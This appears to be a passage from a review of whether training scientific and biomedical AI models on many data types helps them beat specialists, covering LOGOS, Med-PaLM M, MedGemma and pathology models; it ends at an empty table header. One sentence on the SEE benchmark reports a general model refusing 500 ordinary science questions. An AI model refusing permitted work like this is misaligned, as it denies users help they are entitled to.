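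The training data has about 45 billion tokens of proteins, antibodies, small molecules, reactions, porous materials, binding pockets and protein–drug pairs, but no DNA or RNA. The three main models have 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and all started from general language models.

### Starting from a language model

To test whether starting from a language model helped, Li and colleagues erased different parts of one with 0.6 billion weights before training it on the scientific data. The model's embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, its backbone does most of the processing, and its output layer turns the result into a prediction.

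The docking program Vina scored the molecules each version designed. It fits a molecule into a pocket and estimates how strongly the molecule binds, in kilocalories per mole. A lower score means stronger estimated binding.

| Parts that kept their language-model weights | Docking score |
|---|---|
| None (random start) | −6.91 |
| Embedding layer | −6.78 |
| Embedding layer and backbone | −7.21 |
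| All three | −7.43 |

Taken at face value, the difference of 0.52 between the first and last rows means that the designed molecules bind about 2.4 times as strongly at room temperature. The four versions had the same design and task, so this is a case of positive transfer from text. But a docking score has no perfect value, so the difference can't be converted to a transfer gain.

The pretrained embeddings alone did not help, and the gain appeared only with the pretrained backbone. Li and colleagues conclude that the model transfers general skill at handling sequences, such as using context from far back in the string, rather than the meanings of individual tokens. They suggest that language and scientific notation share some abstract structure.

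More ordinary explanations are also possible. Language models' training text usually includes chemistry papers and computer code. Code, like SMILES, requires every opened bracket to be closed, so the network may have learned to close brackets from code rather than prose. Testing a network pretrained only on code, or on text with its words shuffled, would help distinguish these explanations.

The random-start network may also have needed more training. The versions with a pretrained backbone learned much faster and reached a lower final loss, but they also benefited from the computation used to train the original language model. Li and colleagues give a single score for each version, with no measure of variation between runs, and they tested the starting weights only on this task. The result may not hold for predicting toxicity or gene activity. Gato, for example, got no benefit from text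 and image data on one control task and did worse with it on another.

### Keeping text in the mixture

Li and colleagues then mixed increasing proportions of general text into the scientific training data. In models with 0.6, 1 and 3 billion weights, docking scores got worse as the share of text rose.

This doesn't contradict the benefit of starting from a language model. Raffel and colleagues found something similar with T5, where pretraining followed by fine-tuning mostly beat training on everything at once. Fine-tuning probably makes the model lose much of its language ability, as Walrus lost some of its physics. That matters much more to a chemist who wants to ask questions in English than to someone who only wants molecules written as strings.

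Li and colleagues attribute the harm to limited capacity, arguing that a small network that has to stay good at general language has less room for chemistry. If so, the harm should shrink in larger models, as interference between languages did in translation. The largest model in this test had 3 billion weights, and the largest scientific language models have hundreds of times as many. The harm may also have a simpler cause, since if the total amount of training stayed fixed, a larger share of text would have meant less training on science.

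NatureLM, a 2025 model for biology, chemistry and materials, is a partial test of the capacity argument because it describes every task in ordinary language. In the comparison reported by Li and colleagues, its largest version scored −6.91 on drug design, where lower is better. That was well behind the −7.64 of a LOGOS model with about one fifty-sixth as many weights.

The results are more mixed on *retrosynthesis*, working backwards from a target molecule to the ingredients that would make it. The table shows how often a model's first guess was correct, and how often the correct answer was among its first three guesses.

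| Weights | NatureLM, first guess | LOGOS, first guess | NatureLM, first three | LOGOS, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 68.6% | 64.0% | 86.8% | 72.4% |
| 8 billion | 70.2% | 74.8% | 85.9% | 75.6% |

If text uses up scarce capacity, leaving it out should help the smallest models most. But on the first guess, LOGOS was behind NatureLM at 1 billion weights and ahead at 8 billion. With three guesses allowed, NatureLM was ahead at both sizes. This is only weak evidence against the capacity argument, because the two families had different training data. Still, it makes the case for leaving text out look less general than the docking scores suggest.

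### Data that links proteins and molecules

A model that designs drugs needs to know how proteins and molecules relate. Li and colleagues tested whether the 1-billion-weight model could learn this from separate protein and molecule data. To do so, they removed the data linking the two from its pretraining.

| Pretraining data | Docking score |
|---|---|
| No pocket or protein–drug data | −3.57 |
| With pockets and protein–drug pairs, but no translation examples | −6.25 |
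| Everything | −7.64 |

Li and colleagues report that, without the linking data, the model did no better than about chance, even though it had trained on both proteins and molecules. Ma and Narayanan's digit models had the same problem with unpaired pictures and recordings.

The change from −3.57 to −6.25 is weak evidence about transfer because the protein–drug pairs have the same form as the test task, so the model in effect got more target data.

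The *translation examples* write the same pocket in two notations. Alanine, for instance, is A in a protein string and CC(N)C(=O)O in SMILES. These examples contain no drugs, yet adding them improved drug design by 1.39, to −7.64. Li and colleagues believe the examples teach the model to treat a pocket as a chemical structure, which makes it easier to find a molecule that fits.

This may be right, but the model translated only 48% of pocket positions correctly, and the 8-billion-weight version translated 50%. Perfect translation amounts to learning a table with 20 entries, one for each standard amino acid, so it is odd that a model that has half-learned the table should gain so much from it. The version with the translation examples may also have gained from training on more pocket data of any kind. A control with an equal amount of other pocket data would show whether it did.

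### Joint fine-tuning on four tasks

After pretraining, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LOGOS on drug design, retrosynthesis, finding the binding pockets in a protein, and designing *metal-organic frameworks*, which are porous crystals made of metal clusters joined by organic molecules. A single model fine-tuned on all four tasks did better on each one than a separate model fine-tuned on that task alone.

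That is a fairly clean result, and it is unusual for every task to gain. But it concerns only the last stage of training, because the separate models also started from weights pretrained on all seven kinds of data. The fine-tuning sets were small, and Li and colleagues mention that the other tasks may have helped partly by preventing overfitting, much as Kurin and colleagues suspected of special multi-task methods. To measure how much training on many domains helps overall, researchers would have to pretrain a network of the same design on one domain alone, with the same compute. None of the models LOGOS is compared with was trained that way.

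### LOGOS against the specialists

LOGOS beat most of the specialist systems in Li and colleagues' comparison. Its best docking score was −7.76, while the best specialist scored −7.38, even though that specialist used the 3D positions of the protein's atoms and LOGOS didn't. But these scores are a program's estimates, and nobody made the molecules and measured whether they bind. Docking programs also tend to favour larger molecules, so a model can improve its score without designing a better drug.

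LOGOS finds fewer pockets than P2Rank, a program that uses the protein's 3D structure. On two standard test sets, the 8-billion-weight LOGOS model found 66.5% and 58.5% of the pockets, while P2Rank found 72.0% and 68.6%. P2Rank also produced the labels in LOGOS's pretraining data, so LOGOS, like Gato, was trained to imitate a specialist and had little chance of surpassing it. LOGOS did beat four older tools, but a good imitation of P2Rank would do that whether or not data on reactions and crystals had helped. LOGOS's advantage over P2Rank is that it works for proteins whose structure is unknown.

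In retrosynthesis, the 8-billion-weight model's first guess was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the best specialist. When allowed three guesses, it included the right answer 75.6% of the time, below all three specialists. The test reactions come from US patents, as do many of the reactions in one of LOGOS's pretraining databases. Unless Li and colleagues removed the overlap, LOGOS may have trained on some of the test answers.

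LOGOS had its largest margins on improving proteins, such as making a fluorescent protein glow more brightly. It scored 0.93 on the easier version of that task, where the best earlier method scored 0.35. But its fine-tuning data paired poor proteins with proteins near the top of the range, which gave it many examples of excellent answers. Searching for better proteins from poor ones alone is much harder.

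LOGOS did best on several antibody loops that vary little from one antibody to another. On the most variable loop, it recovered 47% of the amino acids, while the best specialist recovered 57%. That specialist had access to the 3D shape of the antibody and its target, which LOGOS lacked because it works only with strings.

### One large model for text and science

Other developers have concluded that they should keep the text and enlarge the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a model with a trillion weights that handles ordinary language, images and more than 100 specialised scientific tasks. The model is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, so only some of the weights are active at a time. The developers continued its pretraining on 6 trillion tokens of text and captioned images.

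They claim that a large enough generalist, trained jointly on general and scientific tasks, can outperform specialised models, even ones trained on similar data. They justify the size by analogy with translation, where a model for hundreds of language pairs may need to be 90 times as large as one for a single pair.

Their comparison changes both the size of the model and the breadth of its training, so the gain could come from either. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem for steady flows by making the joint models and the experts the same size. The equivalent test would compare Intern-S1-Pro with a trillion-weight network that had continued its training only on the specialist's data. That would be expensive, but a smaller pair of models would be enough.

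*Intern-S1-Pro* also warns that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause negative transfer. Part of the developers' remedy is to turn database entries into grammatical sentences and phrase the same scientific question in dozens of ways, so that the scientific data looks more like the rest of the training data. Li and colleagues instead kept each field's own notation in LOGOS. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same model and data, which would be one of the more useful experiments.

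Results from a later model by the same laboratory suggest that a specialist network can still improve a large generalist. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that adding a separate biology network with 4 billion weights raised the average score of a 397-billion-weight generalist from 56.92 to 60.32 on a set of biology tasks. Both networks predict the next token, and a small router sets how much each prediction counts. The developers left the large model's weights unchanged because fine-tuning it on biology might have damaged its other abilities. The gain may come from the biology network's extra training data, which the large model could also have used.

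*SciReasoner* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the broadest range of tasks. The team pretrained a language model on 206 billion tokens of scientific text, general text, DNA, RNA, proteins, molecules and materials, then trained it further on 40 million questions and answers. By their own count, it had the best score on 54 of 103 tasks and was in the top two on 101. The competing systems weren't copies of SciReasoner trained on one field, so the count doesn't measure how much training on many fields helped.

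Wang and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues about text, arguing that earlier scientific models had too little of it, only about 10% in some cases, to hold a conversation or reason across fields. The two groups want different things from a model, so both could be right. Wang and colleagues also observed that step-by-step reasoning in words matters for designing molecules and planning their synthesis, while the model can often answer questions about a molecule's properties without it. If that holds up, text should help more with design than with the property predictions that drug companies make most often.

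### General models against science-specialised ones

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as what a spectrum or a microscope image implies. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised for science averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

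All four specialised models come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern series, so their average reflects the developer as much as specialisation. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba and included its general models in the test, though none ranked near the top.

Size doesn't explain the gap in any simple way. Intern-S1 Pro, with a trillion weights, came last of 28 models at 16.3%. A newer Intern model with 35 billion weights scored 22.0%, one with 397 billion scored 29.0%, and Intern-S2 scored 32.8%, ahead of eight of the general models. One of those eight, Claude Opus 5.5, refused 500 questions, which counted as wrong answers. These newer Intern models beat the much larger older one, so training methods probably matter more than the number of weights. Han and colleagues say their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from scale, training or settings.

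A fairer test would compare a specialised model with the general model it came from. The 35-billion-weight Intern model started as Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's general models, but Qwen3.5 wasn't among the 28. If Qwen3.5 had scored above 22%, that would suggest the scientific training made the model worse.

The types of mistake hint that it might have. Han and colleagues sorted each model's errors by cause. Answering from familiar knowledge when the image showed something else accounted for a median of 21.5% of errors, but about 40% for three of the four specialised models. Heavy training on scientific facts could make a model rely more on what it already knows, although the 397-billion-weight model's share was close to the median, at 24.3%.

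SEE mainly tests how well models read images and reason about them, so it is weak evidence about molecules and sequences written as strings. A model could do badly on it and still be excellent at retrosynthesis. Han and colleagues point out that general language models have also beaten specialised clinical ones on medical tests, which raises similar questions about the benefit of the specialised training.

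### Mixing scientific fields in reasoning data

If language models learn a general way of reasoning about science, worked examples from one field should help with another. Bouras (2026) tested this in *CrossTrace* on the task of proposing a hypothesis from a summary of earlier work. He collected 1,389 examples from papers in biomedicine, AI and areas that combine the two, each listing the steps from existing knowledge to the paper's idea. An existing data set, HypoGen, has similar examples from computer science only.

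He fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-weight language model on 1,180 examples each. One copy's examples came from one source, another's came from the other source, and the third's came half from each. The table shows how similar each model's outputs were to the real papers, with 1 as the maximum similarity. The "core insight" is a phrase of four to six words.

| Training data | Hypothesis, CrossTrace test | Core insight, CrossTrace test | Hypothesis, HypoGen test | Core insight, HypoGen test |
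|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTrace only | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.558 |
| HypoGen only | 0.567 | 0.488 | 0.769 | 0.609 |
| Half of each | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.767 | 0.549 |

On full hypotheses, the mixed model almost matched the better single-source model on both tests, even though it was trained on half as many examples from the relevant source. Bouras takes this as evidence that the examples from the other source made up for the missing half.

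This conclusion doesn't follow without testing one more model, trained on 590 examples from a single source. If that model did just as well, the explanation would be that 590 examples are enough and the rest add little. Fine-tuning on so few examples may mostly teach the expected format, which the untuned model never produced and the fine-tuned models always did.

The mixed model was clearly worse on the core insight than the matching single-source model in both tests. On the HypoGen test, it even scored slightly below the CrossTrace-only model, although half of the mixed model's training data came from HypoGen. The core insight depends more on the content of the field than the other parts of the task do, so training on the mixture may have preserved the general form of the reasoning but lost some of the substance. The test sets have only 107 and 50 examples, though, so small differences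 between the models could be chance.

Bouras also trained a model on 4,720 examples from both sources, and it scored higher than the model trained on CrossTrace alone. But it was trained on four times as many examples, half of them from the same source as the test, so its higher score is weak evidence of transfer between fields. He cites MegaScience, a collection of 1.25 million questions from seven scientific disciplines, as larger-scale evidence that mixtures beat single-field training, with the biggest gains in larger models. His own matched comparison shows only that a mixture can come close to a single-source model.

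## Do generalist biomedical models outperform task specialists?

Generalist biomedical models have outperformed the best published specialists on some tasks and done worse on others. Most of these comparisons don't show whether training on other kinds of data caused the better results, because the models also differed in size or amount of data. Medical data includes scans, photographs and tissue slides as well as the text and sequences that scientific language models learn from, and a single cancer patient may have all of these.

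### Turning a patient's records into tokens

Most of these models combine a language model with an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into tokens the language model can process alongside words. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion weights, takes in each kind of data:

- Clinical notes become word fragments, as in any language model.
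- A 3D scan (CT or MRI) becomes a stack of up to 85 flat slices, which take up 21,760 tokens.
- A slide of stained tissue is too large to process whole, so a program finds the tissue, cuts it into squares and picks up to 126 of them at random. These take up 32,256 tokens.

CT scans need an extra step because the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels of each colour. The scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. The developers use each colour for a different part of this scale. Red covers everything from air to dense bone (−1,024 to 1,024), green covers soft tissue (−135 to 215), and blue covers brain tissue and fresh bleeding (0 to 80). A 10-unit difference between two points in the brain is about one level in red but 32 levels in blue.

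### Med-PaLM M

Google's Med-PaLM M was an early test of whether one set of weights could handle many medical tasks. In *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with PaLM-E, a general model trained on text, images and robot data. They fine-tuned it on 14 tasks at once, using more than a million examples from 12 data sets. The tasks included answering exam questions, writing reports on chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and finding genetic variants. To find variants, the model received DNA readings as an image and chose one of three answers. The model gave all its answers as text, so no task needed its own output head.

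Tu and colleagues had earlier results to compare with Med-PaLM M's on 12 of the 14 tasks. Med-PaLM M did better on five, and they call it competitive on the other seven, though some of those gaps are large. On US medical licensing questions it scored 69.7%, while Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. On short insertions and deletions in DNA, it scored 97.0% on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The specialist had scored 99.4%, so Med-PaLM M was about five times as far from a perfect score.

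Some of the wins were over weak baselines. Med-PaLM M's AUROC on one set of mammograms was 71.8, compared with 64.5 for an earlier result that came from a benchmark covering 19 medical data sets, and probably not from a system tuned for mammograms.

One experiment tests joint training directly. Tu and colleagues trained a second copy of the 84-billion-weight version without the task of labelling abnormalities in chest X-rays, then compared how well the two copies wrote X-ray reports. The copy trained on both tasks did better on all nine measures, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. On the main measure of whether the report mentioned the right conditions, it scored 53.56 out of 100, compared with 52.94 for the other copy. This reduced the error from 47.06 to 46.44, a transfer gain of 1.3%.

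This is a matched comparison, but the gain is small and comes from one run of each copy. Both tasks also use the same chest X-rays, so we can't tell from this whether training on skin photographs or DNA helps with X-rays. On the labelling task, the copy trained on it was better at ranking patients (an AUROC of 78.4, compared with 73.9) but had a lower average F1 (36.8, compared with 44.0).

The tuberculosis experiment better shows what a generalist offers when there is no training data for a task. Med-PaLM M was not trained to diagnose the disease, but it classified 87.7% of 138 chest X-rays correctly. A set of specialist networks trained on that collection got 92.6%.

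Newer models score much higher than Med-PaLM M on the same medical licensing questions. MedGemma 1.5 scores 69.1% with less than a hundredth of Med-PaLM M's weights, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1%. Progress on X-ray reports has been much slower. On a measure of how well a report's findings match the radiologist's, Med-PaLM M scored 26.7 in 2023, MedGemma 1.5 scores 27.2, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 20.8, though the test images may not be exactly the same.

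### BiomedGPT

The largest model in *BiomedGPT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) has 182 million weights, about one three-thousandth as many as the largest Med-PaLM M. It uses a single vocabulary of 59,457 tokens, of which 50,265 stand for pieces of text, 8,192 for pieces of images and 1,000 for positions in an image. The model can therefore fill in a missing part of a scan the same way it fills in a missing word.

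BiomedGPT matched or beat the best earlier results in 16 of 25 experiments. It also classified breast lesions better than all three sizes of Med-PaLM M. But its developers fine-tuned a separate copy for each data set, so these results describe a good starting point for specialists, as with Walrus in physics, rather than a single model that does everything.

To see which parts of the pretraining mattered, the researchers left out one kind of task at a time in a version with 33 million weights. Without training on filling in images, the model got worse at classifying images and answering questions about them, but better at text-only tasks. The image training therefore hurt its performance on text (negative transfer), at least in a very small network. Without training on filling in missing words, the model got worse at everything, including image classification, because it has to write its labels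 as text.

They also pretrained a version on chest X-rays alone and fine-tuned it on other kinds of image. Its accuracy was 8.1% lower than the full model's on skin lesions and 15.2% lower on questions about CT scans, even though it made twice as many passes through the fine-tuning data. They conclude that a medical generalist needs to train on many modalities. However, the X-ray version was also pretrained on only about 17,000 images, compared with almost 600,000 for the full model, and without the text and object-finding tasks. Any of these differences could explain its lower accuracy.

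*Scaling Up Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that enlarging BiomedGPT helped it answer questions about one set of medical images better than earlier models, but the larger version didn't beat the best published results on two others.

### General models against medical ones

MedGemma's developers also tested general models, so we can compare medical training with general ability. The table shows accuracy on six of their tests. Qwen3 VL is a general model from Alibaba, and the version here has 4 billion weights, the same as MedGemma 1.5.

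| Test | MedGemma 1.5 | Qwen3 VL | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| Questions about patients' notes | 80.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Skin photographs | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Tissue images | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| Eye photographs | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| MRI scans | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |

The general models outperform the medical ones on text, even at equal size. That makes sense, since general models already train on medical textbooks and papers, and reasoning also helps with exam questions. Medical images are much rarer on the web, and the medical models usually do better on them.

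The image results probably overstate MedGemma's lead, because it trained on other images from some of the same collections. MedXpertQA is a set of hard questions with text and images that Google lists as unlike MedGemma's training data. MedGemma scored 26.4% on it, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%.

MedGemma started from Gemma 3, a general model, so comparing the two shows what the medical training changed. At 4 billion weights, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 64.7% on MRI scans and from 54.5% to 61.1% on CT scans. But an earlier MedGemma with 27 billion weights was worse than the Gemma 3 of that size at extracting results from laboratory reports. It scored 76, 66, 5 and 69 on four sets of reports, while the general model scored 93, 74, 52 and 89. The new 4-billion-weight version had laboratory reports in its training data, and it beat its general counterpart on all four sets. Medical training therefore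 improved the skills it covered and seems to have damaged one that it left out, much as Walrus lost accuracy on old systems when it learned a new one.

### Scans and photographs

Specialists still have a clear advantage when a task requires precise outlines. *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2025) compared an image-generating version of Gemini, with no training on the tasks, to specialists at marking polyps, blood vessels in the eye and breast tumours. For each task, the comparison used the 5% of images where the specialist did best and the 5% where it did worst. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human's outline.

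| Task | Specialist, easiest 5% | Gemini, easiest 5% | Specialist, hardest 5% | Gemini, hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 97.4 | 87.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Eye blood vessels | 91.5 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 28.3 |
| Breast tumours | 95.2 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 |

The three researchers take the results on the hard cases as a sign that the general model is more robust. But they chose those cases because the specialist did badly on them, which favours any competitor, as it did in the comparison of potency predictions. The same selection favours the specialist on the easy cases. The blood vessel row is the most informative, because the specialist was twice as good there even on its own worst images.

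According to *Super-Generalist* (2026), general medical models trained on scans paired with reports also perform worse than specialists at finding and locating small lesions. This may be partly because reports describe what is wrong with the patient but rarely mark where each lesion is.

The best recent result for a single medical image model comes from *Med-RADIO* (2026), which trained one network to copy the outputs of several existing models, a method called distillation. It then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs for each test. The network matched or beat the strongest specialist on four of five kinds of image, but fell short on tissue images. MedGemma was similarly trained to imitate separate models that its developers had trained on CT scans, MRI scans and tissue slides. Both projects, like Gato, still needed specialists to be built first.

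### Tissue slides

Pathology, the study of diseased tissue, has many pretrained image models, so researchers can compare models that differ mainly in the breadth of their training data. In this field, a "generalist" has usually been trained on slides from many organs, and a "specialist" on slides from one.

*Do Foundation Models Truly Outperform Domain-Specific Models?* (Rabah and Serag, 2026) compares seven generalists with three specialists on 11 data sets of small image patches. In prostate cancer, the generalist UNI2-h beat the specialist HistoEncoder, with AUROCs of 0.956 to 0.977 against 0.908 to 0.964. On images of blood cells from children with leukaemia, the specialist DINOBloom matched the best generalists and was slightly ahead on several data sets. UNI2-h was also the best model for breast cancer, but no public specialist exists for comparison.

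When Rabah and Serag trained models on one data set and tested them on another, performance dropped substantially for both prostate and breast cancer. They judge that the models aren't robust enough to use across different hospitals. How far a model's accuracy falls on a hospital's own slides may matter more to that hospital than a lead of a few points on data from one source.

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports less favourable results for generalists on the same cancer. It compares a specialist, GleasonAI, with two generalists on the same archived samples. The generalists found more of the cancers in most regions but raised more false alarms. As with the metal alloys, a different threshold could explain both differences. GleasonAI agreed with pathologists on the cancer's grade at least as well as the generalists did, and its results changed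 less with the age of the samples.

The two studies differ in how they built the specialist. HistoEncoder was pretrained on prostate tissue, and a simple classifier then used its outputs. All of GleasonAI's layers were trained on the grading task, while the generalists' weights were kept frozen and only the final layers were trained on the same data. Fully fine-tuning the generalists might have closed the gap. Mulliqi (2025), in *Foundation Models -- A Panacea for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology?*, recommends combining the two approaches.

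Specialists have a clearer advantage on brain tissue. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) reports that NeuroFM, a model trained on brain slides, beat general pathology models on brain tasks. The researchers suggest that training on a limited amount of tissue from elsewhere in the body still helped by reducing overfitting.

The choice of pretraining slides can matter more than their number. In *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection*, a study of cancer spreading along nerves, UNI had an F1 score of 0.826 and Virchow-2 had 0.740, although Virchow-2 had pretrained on about 30 times as many slides. The researchers think UNI's slides included more inflamed tissue, which looks similar to invaded nerves. Both models did much better than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

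Training on text as well as images may also help. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compares 19 pathology models on 6,818 patients with lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer. CONCH, which was trained on images with text, came first overall, and Virchow2, which was trained on images alone, was a close second. The models also differ in their training slides and design, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the text helped.

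### Hospitals and shortcuts

Pathology slides look different from one hospital to another because laboratories use different stains and scanners. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) warns that pathology models can learn these differences instead of biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of hospital A's slides show cancer and 20% of hospital B's do. A model trained on equal numbers of slides from both could reach 80% accuracy by recognising each hospital's stain and ignoring the cells, but this rule would be useless at a third hospital.

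As with related molecules, a random split would hide the problem, so researchers need to hold out whole hospitals. More training data doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* points out that many pathology models were pretrained on one public collection or on slides from a single institution, which can make them overfit to that source.

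General language models that accept images may suffer less from these shortcuts. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026), models judged which tissue images were most alike. Pathology models did well when the images came from one source, but their accuracy fell sharply when the images came from different slides or institutions. The general models stayed accurate without any special training, possibly because they have trained on pictures with so many different colours and cameras that they rely less on either. Judging similarity isn't the same as diagnosis, though, and a pathology model with a classifier trained on images from several hospitals might do better.

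### M-Optimus and data on the same patient

The most direct claim that a generalist beats specialists in pathology comes from a developer's blog post, Bioptimus' *From Fragments to Maps* (2026). It describes M-Optimus-1, a model that predicts which genes are active at each point in a slice of tissue. Measuring this in the laboratory costs about $10,000 per sample, while an ordinary stained slide costs about $10. M-Optimus-1 predicts it from the slide alone, or from the slide plus a measurement of the sample's total gene activity. The figures below are the company's own, and the post includes no outside confirmation of them.

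Bioptimus compared a model trained on every type of cancer in its data with models trained on one type each. The all-cancer model was better on every type except glioblastoma, a brain cancer. This exception fits the NeuroFM result, since brain tissue has less in common with other organs. On colon cancer and on head and neck cancer, the all-cancer model's predictions had an over 8% higher correlation with laboratory measurements. The comparison is close to a direct test of positive transfer, but in its post Bioptimus doesn't say how large the specialists were or how carefully it tuned them.

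In a similar test across five hospitals, a model trained on data from all five did at least as well at each hospital as a model trained only on that hospital's data. Adding hospitals can help, perhaps because a model trained on many stains is less likely to depend on any one of them.

The post's headline figure, a 60% improvement over an outside model called DeepSpot, is much weaker evidence because Bioptimus attributes half of the improvement to more data, and DeepSpot had trained on at most 36 slides.

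Another comparison helps to separate two kinds of gain that reports of "multimodal" models often combine. Bioptimus fine-tuned its earlier image-only model on the same data and compared it with M-Optimus-1:

- When both models received only the stained slide, M-Optimus-1 was 12% more accurate. This gain must come from how the company designed and trained it, which may include what it learned from the gene data of other patients.
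- When M-Optimus-1 also received the total gene activity of the sample, its lead rose to 16%. The extra 4% came from having more information about the patient in question.

Only the first kind can be positive transfer. The second kind is useful to a doctor, but a specialist that accepts both inputs could gain from it too. The same problem arises when a generalist receives a patient's history along with a photograph, as Med-PaLM M did for skin lesions, so a fair test would also give the specialist the history.

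On standard tasks such as detecting whether a cancer has spread, the gene data made little difference. M-Optimus-1 had an average AUROC of 0.664, and the image-only model had 0.661.

Few patients have every kind of measurement, which limits how much a model can learn about how the measurements relate. Bioptimus had millions of slides but only thousands of patients with a slide and both kinds of gene data. Med-PaLM M trained on 12 separate data sets, so its X-rays and DNA mostly came from different patients. The digit experiments showed that a model may not learn how two kinds of data relate from separate collections. Bioptimus reports that accuracy was still rising when it used all its training data, and it considers the shortage of matched measurements a bigger limit than the model's design.

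## Which tasks gain most, and does the gain last as their data grows?

Tasks with little data of their own usually gain most from training on other data, and the gain usually shrinks as their own data grows. The amount of data a specialist model needs to catch up varies widely. A few hundred examples can be enough when the task is to simulate a single material. In one set of drug tests, however, a pretrained model's lead grew as the task's data increased.

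### Two shapes of transfer

A learning curve plots a model's score or error against the number of target examples it trained on. Comparing the curves of a joint model and a specialist trained only on the target task can show whether the gain from joint training lasts. If measurements from other tasks act like extra target data, the joint model's advantage disappears once the specialist has plenty of data, but if they improve the best performance the model can reach, the advantage remains.

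Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist's AUROC starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.85 as its data grows. In the head-start column below, 5,000 measurements from other tasks help as much as 250 target measurements. In the last column, they only raise the limit from 0.85 to 0.88.

| Target measurements | Specialist | Joint, head start | Joint, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.563 | 0.676 | 0.593 |
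| 1,000 | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.879 |

Both joint models are slightly ahead at 1,000 measurements, but a test at that size alone couldn't show whether the lead would last. A gain can also become a loss as data grows, as when pooling two proteins' results helped with 20 measurements and hurt with 2,000.

### What learning curves measure

Millinghoffer and colleagues fitted curves like these to their 244 proteins, training on one-tenth to nine-tenths of the compounds. At nine-tenths, joint training produced a statistically significant improvement in AUROC on 137 proteins, before correcting for the 244 tests. The proteins that gained most were those whose fitted ceiling rose most (a rank correlation of 0.51). The gain was not correlated with changes in the speed of learning (−0.01).

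This suggests that the gap will last, but the ceiling is extrapolated. The proteins average about 900 results each, and some have only 100, so the fitted ceiling depends heavily on the last few scores. Those scores also determine the measured gain, so some of the correlation between the ceiling and the gain comes from using the same scores for both.

Task Affinity Grouping (TAG) finds which tasks help each other with less compute, using a single training run. It updates the shared weights for one task and records whether another task's loss falls. This measures the effect of one more training step on existing data, but a laboratory deciding whether to run more experiments needs to know how more data would affect predictions for new compounds, which a learning curve measures.

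TAG's scores were nearly unrelated to the transfer effects fitted from the learning curves. Most of the rank correlations between them were below 0.07, and the highest was 0.26. TAG also found no grouping of the proteins that reliably beat training on all of them together. But learning curves take far more compute, because they need a new training run for each amount of data, and Millinghoffer and colleagues haven't yet used theirs to build a better model.

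### Kinases and a mostly empty table

Most of the proteins in that study are *kinases*, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Humans have over 500 kinases, and many cancer drugs work by blocking one or more. Kinases bind the same fuel molecule in similar pockets, so a drug that blocks one often blocks several. This overlap should make joint training useful.

Luukkonen, Meijer and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Modeling of Sparse Protein Kinase Activity Data*, collected 216,858 public results for 82,982 molecules and 198 kinases. Only 1.3% of the possible molecule-kinase pairs have a result, an average of fewer than three kinases per molecule. The researchers put each molecule on the same side of the training-test split for every kinase, and tested the models both on a random selection of molecules and on molecules unlike those in training. The table shows the average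 R², where 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

| Model | Random test, alone | Random test, joint | Unfamiliar molecules, alone | Unfamiliar molecules, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.54 | – | 0.15 | – |

Joint training raised the network's scores by 0.05 to 0.11, allowing for rounding. But its predictions for unfamiliar molecules were still nearly useless, and random forests trained on one kinase at a time beat the joint network on both tests. The network's gain may also be inflated, because the researchers tuned the settings for the joint network and reused them for the single-kinase networks.

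When Luukkonen and colleagues added the 132 kinases with the fewest results to the 66 best-measured kinases, predictions for those 66 didn't improve. Filling in the missing results with a random forest's predictions didn't help either, and filling them in with averages cut the network's R² on the random test from 0.52 to 0.02.

### Shocks and fracture

*Out-of-Distribution Transfer of PDE Foundation Models to Material Dynamics Under Extreme Loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining helps on new physics tasks. It used two models pretrained mainly on fluids, Poseidon with 21 million weights and MORPH with 7 million. The new tasks were an explosive shock passing through layers of material and cracks spreading through tungsten. Each model received the first snapshot of a simulation and predicted the last one directly. For comparison, the researchers also trained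 the same networks from random weights on the same simulations.

| New task (training simulations) | Poseidon | MORPH |
|---|---|---|
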